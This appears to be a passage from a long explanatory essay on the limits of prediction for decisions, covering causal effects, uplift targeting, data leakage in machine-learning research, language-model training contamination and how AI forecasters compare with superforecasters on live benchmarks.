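Other studies support the finding that judges predict poorly. According to Courthouse News' *Can Algorithms Help Judges Make Decisions*, Ashesh Rambachan of MIT estimated that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Courthouse News wrongly concluded that algorithms would be 20 percent more accurate, but the figure is a share of judges, not a gain in accuracy. Rambachan also warned that replacing judges would not necessarily give better results, depending on what the justice system is trying to achieve. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*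 that 90 percent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

Bail fits the umbrella pattern reasonably well, since the judge wants to know how a defendant would behave if released, and jailing the defendant does not change the answer. The pattern no longer fits once the court has options besides jail and release. A text reminder might help a forgetful defendant a great deal and do nothing for one who intends to flee, even if both are equally likely to miss the hearing.

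Deciding whether to give judges the software is closer to a causal question, like deciding whether to hold a rain dance. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that an organisation that uses a model should measure how it changes decisions and outcomes, as it would for any other policy. Measuring the model's accuracy isn't enough, because a judge may ignore the score. Experiments can also mislead. In one trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a single judge saw risk scores for even-numbered cases but not for odd-numbered ones. Raji and Liu point out that a judge who wants to treat all defendants alike might disregard scores that appear only half the time, but follow them more closely if they appeared in every case. In that case, the trial would understate the effect of adopting the scores.

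### Hotel prices and pneumonia

In the examples so far, the main difficulty was getting a good prediction, but sometimes acting on a good prediction does harm.

Hotels charge more when demand is high. Imagine a seaside hotel with 100 rooms that fills 40 of them at $100 a night in January and 90 at $200 in August. A program fitted to these records would learn that higher prices go with fuller hotels. If a guest paid $200, the program will correctly infer that the hotel was probably busy. But if the manager asks how to fill the empty rooms in January, the same pattern suggests doubling the price, which would drive away most of the 40 guests.

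An out-of-sample test would not reveal the problem. The test cases come from the same hotel with the same pricing habits, so high prices go with full rooms there too. Athey (2019) explains in *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics* that a test set shows actual outcomes, which can be checked against predictions, but doesn't show causal effects, so it can't be used to check a causal estimate in the same way.

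Giving the program the month as well as the price would help, but not if the hotel also raises its prices for conferences and sunny weekends. The analyst would have to know every reason for a price change that also affects demand. Economists often look instead for price changes that happened for reasons unrelated to demand. Athey's example is a shift in a firm's costs. If the hotel raised its prices because electricity became more expensive, a fall in bookings afterwards is better evidence of how guests respond to a higher price. This method, called instrumental variables, uses only the price variation that comes from changes in costs. Athey notes that a model of this kind may predict sales very badly while a plain regression predicts them well. Economists accept the worse predictions to get an unbiased estimate of the effect.

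The stakes can be higher in medicine. In the mid-1990s researchers trained several models to estimate which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Rich Caruana and colleagues explained in 2015 that doctors often sent these patients straight to intensive care because they knew asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The treatment worked so well that patients with asthma died less often than other patients.

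The pattern was real, and it would have held in new patients from the same hospitals. Suppose that 5 in 100 asthma patients die with intensive care, that 25 would die if they stayed at home, and that 10 in 100 other patients die. Ranking the asthma patients safest is correct as a forecast of deaths under the usual treatment. But a hospital that used the ranking to decide whom to send home would start with the asthma patients, who most need hospital care.

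The hospital needed a counterfactual prediction, an estimate of what would happen under a treatment these patients had not received. Its records offered little basis for one because so few asthma patients had gone without intensive care. Adding more patients would not have helped unless doctors had treated some of them differently. *Prediction Policy Problems* avoids this problem in its surgery example because everyone in its data had the operation, which was a feature of the study design rather than the algorithm. The later paper *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* concludes that developers of medical models should look first at changes in treatment and patients' outcomes, and only then at accuracy.

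### Ranking customers by risk or by effect

Companies often try to keep customers by predicting who is most likely to leave and sending those people offers. Suppose a company has one offer to give. Customer A is 80 percent likely to leave whatever the company does. Customer B is 40 percent likely to leave without the offer and 20 percent likely with it. If the company ranks customers by risk, it will give the offer to A, where it has no effect, even though the offer would halve B's chance of leaving.

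A third customer, C, has only a 10 percent chance of leaving and has forgotten that the contract has run out. An offer might remind C. If each offer costs $10 and keeping a customer is worth $100, the results are as follows.

| Customer | Chance of leaving without offer | Chance of leaving with offer | Average gain from the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | −$10 |
| B | 40% | 20% | $10 |
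| C | 10% | 15% | −$15 |

Statisticians write the quantity the company needs as

$$\tau(x) = E[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x\,]$$

Here Y(1) is what a customer would do if they received the offer, Y(0) is what the same customer would do without it, and x is what the company knows about the customer. An ordinary prediction of who will leave estimates only Y(0). A company can't observe both outcomes for the same customer, but it can send the offer to a random half of its customers and compare similar customers in the two halves.

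Customers like C exist. *Why Retention Plans Don't Work*, an interview published by Knowledge at Wharton, describes a study by the marketing researchers Eva Ascarza, Raghuram Iyengar and Martin Schleicher of a phone company that recommended cheaper plans to some customers. Over the next three months, 10 percent of the customers who received a recommendation left, compared with 6 percent of those who did not.

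*Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) used two field experiments to compare ways of choosing which customers to contact in a retention campaign. The customers most likely to leave were not necessarily the best ones to target, and companies kept significantly more customers when they chose whom to contact by estimated response to the campaign instead of risk of leaving. Ascarza concluded that some retention campaigns fail because the company sends a reasonable offer to the wrong people.

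In the article by Chipman, Athey cited one firm where the customers at high risk of leaving and the customers whom the firm could best influence overlapped by only 50 percent. How useful the risk score was for finding customers the firm could influence depends on the size of the groups. If each group contained half of the firm's customers, random selection would also produce a 50 percent overlap, so the score was useless for this purpose. If each contained a tenth, random selection would produce a 10 percent overlap, so the score was a decent but wasteful guide.

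### Reminders to apply for student aid

The fullest comparison is in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023). American students have to renew their application for federal financial aid every year. In an experiment with more than 53,000 community college students in 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and the research organisation ideas42 sent randomly chosen students extra texts and emails about renewing. The messages raised the share who filed by the deadline from 37 to 43 percent in 2017 and from 38 to 50 percent in 2018.

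Athey and colleagues asked which students the university should have contacted in 2017 if it could reach only half. One option is to contact the students least likely to file on their own, since they seem to need the most help. To identify them, the researchers trained a model on the students who had received no extra messages.

The alternative was to use a causal forest to estimate the effect of the messages on each kind of student. This method repeatedly divides students into groups by traits such as age and grades, choosing the divisions that make the effect differ most between groups. Within each group, it estimates the effect by subtracting the filing rate of students who got no messages from the rate of those who did. It does this 3,000 times on different samples of the data and combines the results.

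The researchers could evaluate each plan without trying it out because the messages had gone to randomly chosen students. They looked at the students whose treatment matched the plan, meaning those it would contact who had received messages and those it would skip who had not. They always scored a plan on students they had not used to build it.

Contacting half the students at random would achieve half of the total benefit. Contacting the half predicted to be least likely to file achieved less than a third of it, so targeting by that prediction was worse than choosing at random. Targeting with the causal forest achieved about 68 percent. A simpler method achieved about 75 percent, even though it relied heavily on the same prediction.

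In that simpler method the researchers assumed that a message adds the same amount to every student's log-odds of filing:

$$P(\text{files}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha(x)+\beta t)}}$$

The term α(x) comes from the prediction of what the student would do without messages, t is 1 if the student gets them and 0 otherwise, and β is the effect of the messages, a single number that has to be estimated from an experiment. If β is 0.4, the messages raise a student's chance from 50 to 60 percent, but only from 5 to 7 percent or from 95 to 97 percent for students who start near either extreme. The best students to contact are those in the middle, because a text is unlikely to change what students do if they have nearly given up on college or always file early.

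These results only partly support the slogan "prediction is not causation." Predicting who would file was easy, but estimating the effect for each kind of student was difficult because the differences were modest and the data noisy. Contacting the students most likely to file worked well, and for large campaigns it beat using the causal forest. But nobody could have known in advance whether to start at the top, middle or bottom of a list ranked by likelihood of filing. Athey and colleagues also cite work by Fernández-Loría and Provost showing that ranking by a predicted outcome can be the better choice when estimates of the effect are very noisy. A small firm with little experimental data may have estimates that noisy.

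The ranking could easily be different for a stronger form of help. An adviser who completed the form with each student might be most useful to those at the bottom of the ranking. The experiment tested only light reminders, which the university had designed to work well on average rather than for particular groups.

### Which kind of help a student needs

The student-aid experiment had one intervention, but most teachers and doctors have several to choose from. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) proves that a prediction of the outcome is rarely the most useful information for choosing among them.

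In their main example, a student returns for a second year only if two conditions hold, such as having enough time to study and having mastered the mathematics the course requires. Each condition fails independently for one student in four. In a college of 1,600 students, 900 meet both conditions, 300 lack only time, 300 lack only the mathematics and 100 lack both. Financial aid solves the lack of time by letting a student give up a job, and tutoring solves the lack of mathematics. Either kind of help costs $5,000, each student can receive only one, and keeping a student is worth $10,000 to the college.

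A perfect forecast of who will drop out would identify all 700 students but not what each of them needs. If the college gave them all financial aid, it would spend $3.5 million and keep only the 300 who lacked only time, which is worth $3 million. It would be $500,000 better off ignoring the forecast and spending nothing.

A survey that asks only about time would identify 400 students. Aid for them costs $2 million and still keeps 300, a gain of $1 million. A measurement that picked out exactly the 300 who lack time and are otherwise prepared would raise the gain to $1.5 million. Liu and colleagues call such a measurement pivotal, and suggest that a Pell grant, an American award for students in financial need, comes close because holders must also be in good academic standing.

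These three sources of information rank in the opposite order as predictors of dropping out. The perfect forecast makes no mistakes, while guesses based on the survey about time would be wrong about 300 students, and guesses based on the pivotal measurement would be wrong about 400. A college that chose whichever data best predicted dropping out would therefore choose the least useful of the three.

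Liu and colleagues prove more generally that, when an outcome is either good or bad, knowing it in advance is the best guide to action only if the same action would fix a bad outcome for everyone. If tutoring prevented every dropout, the college would only need to know which students were going to drop out without it.

The proof assumes that the college knows how time and mathematics combine to determine who returns, and that it could measure any combination of the two. Real colleges know less, and a dropout forecast may be the best information they have. A forecast also regains some value when help is cheap. At $2,000 a student, giving aid to all 700 would cost $1.4 million and bring a gain of $1.6 million. The theorem is therefore a poor reason to discard a working forecast, though it does give the college good reason to ask what else it could find out for the same money.

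### What the economists had already allowed for

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb address this problem in their 2018 book. They sort predictions using the former American defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld's remarks about what people know and don't know, and add a category he left out, "unknown knowns", in which a machine gives a confident but wrong answer because it gets the direction of causation wrong. Hotel prices are one of their examples. Another comes from the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who described an experimental program of the 1980s that learned from grandmasters' games. Grandmasters usually win after sacrificing their queen, because they do it only when it leads to victory. The program learned to associate the sacrifice with winning, so it gave up its own queen for almost nothing and lost.

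The formal model in their 2019 chapter leaves less room for such cases. It assumes that the decision maker's action x does not change the state of the world θ, so the probability of each state after a signal, F(θ|s), does not depend on x. This is the umbrella condition, and the results about when prediction and judgment are complements depend on it.

The economists could reply that a customer's response is also part of the state of the world. If θ includes the fact that B would stay if offered a discount and leave otherwise, the offer does not change θ, and the model still applies. Estimating that fact would also count as prediction under their broad definition. This reply preserves the theory but makes premise 2 harder to defend, because no company has records of what the same customer did both with and without an offer, whereas a bank does have records of whether each past borrower repaid.

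Pure umbrella problems can also require causal knowledge. For decades, weather services have made forecasts with programs that simulate how heat, air and moisture move, though someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only the forecast. Newer programs learn mostly from records of past weather, and some forecast very well, but those records are partly reconstructions made with the older simulations. Causal knowledge also helps an analyst decide which variables to include and which cases to leave out. Kleinberg and colleagues, for example, excluded deaths in the first month after surgery because they knew that the operation itself can kill patients.

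Experiments can supply the missing data about effects, but they can require withholding help from some people. In 2017 the City University of New York left about 12,600 students without the extra messages so that researchers could measure what the messages did. Given the average effect, roughly 800 of those students missed a deadline they would otherwise have met. If premise 4 is right about data, results like these should become more valuable as prediction gets cheaper, but cheaper prediction does not make them easier to collect.

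## The charge that predictive analytics only fits the past

The student-aid experiment measured an effect that old records could not have revealed. Some critics doubt that old records are a good basis even for forecasts. They charge that most predictive analytics, software that companies use to score customers, borrowers and employees on their likely behavior, only fits past data.

The most persuasive version of the charge is based on how easily a search through old data finds a match. Suppose an analyst collects 5,000 yes-or-no facts unrelated to voting, such as whether a certain football team won its last match, from the months before each of the last ten two-party elections. Ten elections can turn out in 1,024 ways, so about five of the facts will match all ten winners by luck. An analyst who publishes only those five seems to have a flawless method, but each fact has an even chance of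 being wrong about the next election. Holding some elections back for a test helps, unless the analyst keeps trying facts until one passes the test too.

Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, writes in the University of Sydney's *Predictive algorithms are no better at telling the future* that algorithms trained on a company's records "do not predict, but rather extrapolate". The computer scientist Judea Pearl told *Quanta Magazine* in 2018 that the achievements of deep learning amount to "just curve fitting".

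Gal's version of the charge goes too far. Every forecast draws on the past, and so does the intuition that Gal advises managers to trust instead. Gal also dismisses probabilities as meaningless because nobody can be completely certain of the future, but anyone can check a probability against enough cases. If a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain on each of 100 days and it rains on about 70 of them, the forecaster described the risk well.

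Some companies that repeat the charge sell an alternative, such as the London firm causaLens, which has marketed causal software as a remedy for machine learning that relies on correlation. Vendors of predictive software have the opposite interest. Neither side is right or wrong because of what it sells, but a vendor chooses examples of failed models that help sell its product, so they are poor evidence of how often models fail.

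The charge combines four claims, any of which could be true without the others: that nobody tests the models on later events, that leakage inflates their scores, that they repeat facts about a person's background, and that they forecast individual lives poorly.

### Elections "predicted" after the vote

In 2010 Andranik Tumasjan and three colleagues reported that parties' shares of Twitter mentions before the 2009 German election had come close to their shares of the vote, with an error not much larger than that of the polls. Many similar studies followed. Gayo-Avello (2012) reviewed them in *I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter* and could not find "a single paper predicting a future result". The researchers had all waited for the result and then shown that they could have predicted it.

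Researchers who already knew the results had many choices about which data to count. Andreas Jungherr and colleagues pointed out that the German study had counted only parties already in parliament, and that its accuracy depended on which days of tweets it included. Had it counted the Pirate Party, which was very popular online, the method would have predicted victory for a party that received 2 percent of the vote.

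Gayo-Avello had tried similar methods on tweets from the 2008 American presidential campaign. The methods showed Barack Obama winning every state, even Texas, partly because young city dwellers wrote so many of the tweets. Researchers seldom publish such failures, so the published record makes the methods look better than they are.

Researchers had also compared their results with chance, which is an easy standard to beat. Sitting politicians usually win, so Gayo-Avello recommended comparing any method with the rule that the incumbent will be re-elected. One study of the 2010 American elections reached 81 percent precision using facts such as party and incumbency, and 88 percent after adding Twitter data. The tweets may have helped, but a reader who saw only the 88 percent figure would have greatly overestimated their contribution.

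Gayo-Avello observed that there are elections virtually all the time, so anyone with a working method could forecast the next one. It is fair to ask for such a forecast, and the studies did not provide one. But the studies were few. The related *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data* (Gayo-Avello, 2012) mainly covers ten studies of 16 elections, according to a summary in *Predicting the 2020 US Presidential Election with Twitter* (2021). Ten academic studies of one website in its early years tell us little about the software a bank or supermarket uses.

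Google Flu Trends was tested on later data, though critics often group it with models that only fit the past. Google launched the service in 2008 to estimate current flu levels from searches, one or two weeks before official figures came out. The developers compared 50 million common search terms with records of doctor visits and kept the 45 that matched best. They then tested the model on data they had held back, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the official figures.

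The service then missed the start of the 2009 flu pandemic, which began outside the usual season. David Lazer and three colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that even after Google revised the model, it overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. At one point its estimate was more than double the official figure. Projections from two-week-old official figures were more accurate.

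Lazer and his colleagues blamed part of the failure on the way Google matched search terms to the data. With 50 million terms and only 1,152 data points, some terms will match by chance, and the developers had to weed out searches about high school basketball, which is also popular in winter. People's searches and Google's search engine also changed. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. That year, Shihao Yang, Mauricio Santillana and S. C. Kou combined searches with recent official figures, refitted their model every week, and got much smaller errors on past seasons.

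Flu Trends shows that a model can pass a test on held-out data and still fail in use. But it is a poor example of a model that nobody tests on later events, because Google published each estimate before the official figure arrived, which let outsiders discover the errors.

### Answers that leak into the test

Even a test on held-out cases proves little if the model has been given information about the answers. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes a study that predicted whether patients had high blood pressure, partly from whether they took drugs for it. The test doesn't expose this problem because the clue works just as well for held-out patients as for those in the training data. But the clue is useless for a new patient whom no doctor has diagnosed.

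A very high score can be a warning that a model's data reveals the outcome it is supposed to predict. *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025) describes a model for predicting which engineering students would drop out, which scored a perfect 1.00 in every test. This made the researchers suspicious, and they found that the data included each student's current enrolment status and whether the student had graduated. Without those two variables, the score was about 0.94. A leak that raised a score from 0.70 to 0.80 would have looked less odd, and the researchers might never have searched for it.

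Leakage can also come from how analysts prepare data. Few of a phone company's customers leave in any month, so analysts often add artificial leavers, each a blend of two similar real ones. If they do this before splitting the data into training and test sets, the test set will contain near-copies of customers the model was trained on. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of a public dataset of phone customers, cites studies in which this mistake inflated scores on childbirth records and on a benchmark for credit-card fraud.

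Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, looked for reviews in which researchers had checked their own field for such errors. They found 22 reviews from 17 fields, which identified 294 affected papers. Their running list, on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers by May 2024. The share of papers with errors varies greatly between reviews.

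| Field and year of review | Papers reviewed | Papers with errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, 2023 | 171 | 156 | 91% |
| Molecular biology, 2012 | 59 | 42 | 71% |
| Neuropsychiatry, 2020 | 100 | 53 | 53% |
| Radiology, 2021 | 62 | 16 | 26% |
| Software engineering, 2018 | 58 | 11 | 19% |
| Neuroimaging, 2021 | 122 | 18 | 15% |

Kapoor and Narayanan call their total a lower bound, because most of the reviewers read only the papers, and some errors are visible only in the code. But decisions about how to count can also lower the figure. The survey's 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, listed all 62 radiology papers as affected, and the later list has 16.

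Kapoor and Narayanan also reran the analyses from four papers in leading political science journals. The papers had reported that complex machine-learning models predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old method. In one, the model had access to variables that stood in for the outcome. In another, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not meaningfully better than logistic regression.

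*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) later measured how much different kinds of leakage change models' scores across 2,047 datasets. A score is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case, such as a borrower who defaults, above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Choosing the best of several model settings by their test scores added 0.040 on average, and reporting only the luckiest of several random starting points added 0.045. A variable that contains the answer can make guesswork look like an excellent forecast, but these smaller mistakes could only create the appearance of a modest improvement.

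In medicine, *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) finds that studies with more severe leakage report higher accuracy. A 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* had more than 600 citations before anyone found leakage in it, according to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*.

The claim that leakage inflates scores is therefore well supported for academic research. Leakage makes the published evidence unreliable, though the claims that evidence was meant to support may still be true. A company has a further safeguard if it uses a model on new cases, because clues that exist only in old records will be missing, but it may already have paid for the software by then.

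### Forecasts from a person's background

A model can pass an honest test on later events and still use little more than a person's age, race or place of birth. Hardt and Kim (2022), in *Is Your Model Predicting the Past?*, propose a way to find out. They separate background variables W, which were settled before the person had any say, from the other facts X that the model uses. The model's output is h(X), and Y is the outcome. A pure backward predictor satisfies

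$$h(X) \perp Y \mid W$$

which means that among people with the same background, the output has no relation to what happens to them. For a pure forward predictor,

$$h(X) \perp W$$

so knowing people's backgrounds does not help anyone guess their scores. Most models fall somewhere in between. Deleting W from the data does not settle the matter, because other facts often reveal it, as a first name can reveal a person's age.

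The test compares the model with the best prediction from background alone, which Hardt and Kim call a backward baseline. For example, suppose two towns have the same number of borrowers, and 10 percent default in Ashford and 30 percent in Benton. The baseline assigns each borrower their town's default rate. Its average squared error is 0.09 in Ashford and 0.21 in Benton, or 0.15 overall. A bank's model also gives everyone in Ashford a 10 percent risk, but it correctly divides Benton into a half with a 10 percent risk and a half with a 50 percent risk. That reduces the error in Benton to 0.17 and the overall error to 0.13, which is 0.02 lower than predicting from the town alone.

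An outsider can estimate the same figure without knowing who defaulted. If the model's scores are accurate on average in a suitable sense, then

$$E\big[(h(X)-g(W))^2\big] = E\big[(Y-g(W))^2\big] - E\big[(Y-h(X))^2\big]$$

where g(W) is the average score for people with a given background. The left side measures how much scores vary among people from the same town. In Benton each score is 0.2 from the town's average, which gives 0.04, and in Ashford the scores do not vary at all. The overall average is 0.02, as before. An auditor who has only the scores and the borrowers' towns can therefore check a model that a company keeps secret.

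Hardt and Kim applied the test to an American survey of 28,512 people's health care in 2019. They used answers from an early interview to predict whether a person's use of health care over the whole year would be high or low. Models that used only demographic facts, such as age, race, marital status and languages spoken, were nearly as accurate as models that used all the answers. This held for three methods.

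For a health service, this means the extra questions added little. Sending help to people with high scores would be almost the same as sending it to certain demographic groups and picking people within each group at random. But the task divided people into two groups of roughly equal size, so the result may not hold for a hospital that wants to find the one patient in a hundred who will need the most care. In that case, a recent diagnosis could matter much more than age.

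The choice of background variables also needs justification. Hardt and Kim found that the number of earlier convictions accounts for all the predictive power of COMPAS, a commercial score of the risk that a defendant will reoffend. A conviction is in the past, but unlike a place of birth, it usually reflects something the person did. They acknowledge that time alone can't determine what counts as background.

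In 2023 Juan Perdomo, Hardt and two colleagues studied Wisconsin's system for identifying pupils at risk of not finishing school. Its forecasts were accurate but relied mostly on pupils' surroundings, such as the share of children in their school who qualified for free or reduced-price lunches. The state could have found most of the at-risk pupils by looking for poor schools. The study supports the claim that some models repeat facts about background, but not the wider charge that they only fit the past, because pupils finished school at about the rates the system predicted.

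### How predictable a life is

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well anyone could predict the course of individual lives. Since around 2000, researchers had followed several thousand children born in large American cities, interviewing their families at birth and when the child was one, three, five and nine. In 2017 Matthew Salganik and colleagues had data from age 15 that other researchers had not yet seen, and they invited teams to predict six outcomes at that age, including the child's grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether it was short of money for necessities.

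The organisers gave the teams 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, along with the age-15 outcomes for half of them. They kept part of the rest secret until the contest closed, so no team could adjust its model to match. In all, 160 teams submitted predictions. The organisers scored them by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}$$

where ŷ is the prediction, y the outcome and ȳ the average outcome among the families in the training data. Predicting the average for everyone scores 0, and perfect predictions score 1.

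The best scores were about 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and 0.05 for the other outcomes. A score of 0.19 reduces the typical error by only about 10 percent compared with predicting the average grade for every child. The winning models were only slightly better than a simple regression with four variables, three about the mother at the child's birth and one about the child or family at age nine.

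These results predate the current generation of AI. Better methods might predict more accurately, but later work suggests limits to the improvement. Ian Lundberg, Salganik and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families and reported in 2024 that the survey had missed some events that changed children's lives, while others could hardly have been in any survey. No method can recover information that is missing from the data. There were also only 4,242 families for 12,942 variables, so some patterns may have been present but undetectable.

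More data does help with some outcomes. In 2023 Germans Savcisens and colleagues trained a model called life2vec on Danish records of jobs, income and health. They used it to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die in the four years after the records ended. In a sample split evenly between people who died and people who survived, the model was right about 79 percent of the time, better than the other methods they tried. Since far fewer than half of people that age die within four years, the model would be wrong about most of the people it flagged in the general population.

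Kapoor and Narayanan made a broader case against decisions based on such forecasts with Angelina Wang and Solon Barocas, described in Normal Tech's *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*. They read 387 news articles, reports and competition descriptions and found 47 real applications of what they call predictive optimization, in which an organisation makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour. They picked the eight most consequential applications, in areas such as child welfare, lending and hiring, and collected seven criticisms from more than 100 papers. Three of these are that social outcomes are hard to predict, that the available data often measures the wrong thing, and that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. They concluded that all seven criticisms applied to all eight applications.

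That is a strong argument for asking developers to prove that their systems work, as the four researchers recommend. It is weaker evidence of how widely the criticisms apply. The researchers chose the eight cases for their importance, so these may not resemble the other 39, and they relied on their own arguments where earlier studies were lacking. A system can also be open to a criticism and still be better than the alternative. In the New York bail study, the model made many mistakes but appeared to make fewer than the judges.

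### Language models that have read the answers

Language models make the problem of leakage worse, because their training data includes so much of what people have written about past events. A model that "predicts" the 2020 election may simply remember who won. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, work out when a researcher can trust a test on old texts. They call their condition "no training leakage" and write it, in slightly simplified notation, as

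$$E\left[\sum_r D_r\left(\frac{q_r^{T|D}}{q_r^{T}}-1\right)\ell(Y_r,\hat{m}(r))\right]=0$$

Here r is a text, such as a news headline, D is 1 if the researcher's sample includes it, and ℓ is the penalty for the model's error. The denominator is the probability that the text ended up where it did, inside or outside the training data. The numerator is the same probability given that the researcher picked the text. If the researcher tends to pick texts that the model has already seen, the ratio differs from 1. If the model also does better on those texts, the test will overstate its ability.

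To look for such leakage, they gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, descriptions of 10,000 bills introduced in Congress between 1973 and 2016 and asked whether each would pass. Its answers were correct for 91.2 percent of the House outcomes and 92.5 percent of the Senate ones. Answering "no" every time would have been more accurate, at 92.6 and 94.0 percent, because only 7.4 percent of the bills passed the House and 6.0 percent passed the Senate.

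A second test gives better evidence of leakage. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the first half of each description, it completed 344 of them word for word. Telling it to ignore everything after the bill's date reduced this only to 330. With 10,000 financial headlines from 2019, the same instruction raised the number of exact completions from 60 to 73. Ludwig and colleagues also cite a study in which Covid-19 appeared in more than a quarter of an older model's answers about risks facing companies in late 2019.

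The surest remedy is to test a model with fixed, published weights only on documents that appeared later. Confidential records that never entered any public collection can also work. A random sample from a known set of old documents satisfies the condition too, but it measures performance only on that set, including any parts the model has memorised. A high score on papers from 2000 to 2020 would not show how well the model will do on next year's papers.

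### Forecasts made before the event

Nobody can fit a forecast to an outcome that has not happened yet. *ForecastBench* (2024) therefore tests forecasters on 1,000 regularly updated questions whose answers are unknown when they submit their predictions. In its first round, expert forecasters beat the best language model.

The experts were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Researchers often compare forecasters by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 0 for perfect forecasts and 0.25 for answering 50 percent every time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, then the best model in the comparison, and 0.081 for the superforecasters.

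By July 2026 the difference had almost disappeared. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, gathers current news and combines forecasts from several models. It ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, websites where people trade or pool their forecasts.

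Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the answer, but the institute also lists the age of the human forecasts as a limitation and planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also asks whether the AI systems are forecasting or copying the current market price, which was supplied with the questions.

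*The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous Dominus (2026), tested this charge on 423,396 resolved forecasts. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none demonstrably beat it after correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it. On a scale where always answering 50 percent scores 50, the benchmark's own basic models scored 51.5 when they weren't given the price and 68.1 when they were. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

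Those basic models added almost nothing of their own on market questions. The evidence about Cassi is harder to interpret, since Dominus stresses that resembling a market price does not prove copying. The superforecasters also saw the price, and only 57 of their market questions have been resolved, so luck could explain why they rank just above or below a machine.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments that use fresh human forecasts and hide them from the AI entrants, called bots. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, then compared their combined forecasts with the professionals' combined forecasts. Wilson (2026) gives the latest figures in *FutureEval Summer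 2026 Results*, published on 1 December.

| Tournament | Bot team's score against professionals | Statistically clear win for professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of zero means the teams did equally well. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did, and −0.26 means about 0.3 percent less. The summer difference is tiny compared with the variation between questions (p = 0.935). This does not prove the teams were equal, and individual professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and bots together. Adding more bots did not help, as a team of all 274 summer entrants scored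 −12.08.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots also held first, fourth and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to the public, on 20 August 2026. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, and now thinks they are close.

Live results deserve more weight than the many papers that claim a machine has matched superforecasters on questions already resolved. *AI forecasting in 2026* explains that Metaculus does not consider such tests conclusive, because information about the answers can leak into them. The live contests refute the idea that AI can only describe the past, but their evidence covers general-purpose language models that search the news and answer questions about public events over a few months. A company selling a score for job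 applicants can't cite those results as evidence that its score works.

### Whether "most" is the right word

Nobody has counted how many of the predictive systems on sale would pass a test on later events. The closest figures come from Princeton University's list of 41 reviews of academic papers. Twenty of the reviews state how many papers they examined, and together they found errors in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55 percent. A single review in law accounts for 156 of the 560, and without it the share drops to 48 percent.

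Even the higher figure can't be applied to research in general, because the list includes only reviews that found errors. It would omit a field where reviewers looked and found none. The papers also differ from commercial products, because a researcher can publish a score and move on, while a company that uses a model will see some of the model's mistakes.

Banks constantly see predictions tested against later events. A fraud detector scores each card payment before anyone knows whether the customer will dispute it, and the disputes arrive over the following weeks. Demand forecasts are tested even sooner, since a supermarket can compare its estimate of Tuesday's bread sales with the actual sales on Tuesday night. Across thousands of products and shops, a model that only fitted the past would soon cause noticeable waste and empty shelves.

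Complex models can do poorly in such tests. In the M5 competition of 2020, teams forecast 28 days of Walmart sales from earlier records. The winner's error was about 22 percent lower than that of the best of the organisers' standard benchmarks, a form of exponential smoothing, which gives recent sales more weight than old ones. But only 7.5 percent of the 5,507 teams beat that benchmark, so a retailer could gain a good deal from the right model but nothing from a typical one.

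Daily checks also have gaps. A bank never learns whether a payment it refused was honest, just as a court never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A shop that sells out of bread by noon knows that its forecast was too low but not by how much. If it records the sales as the day's demand, the next forecast will be too low as well.

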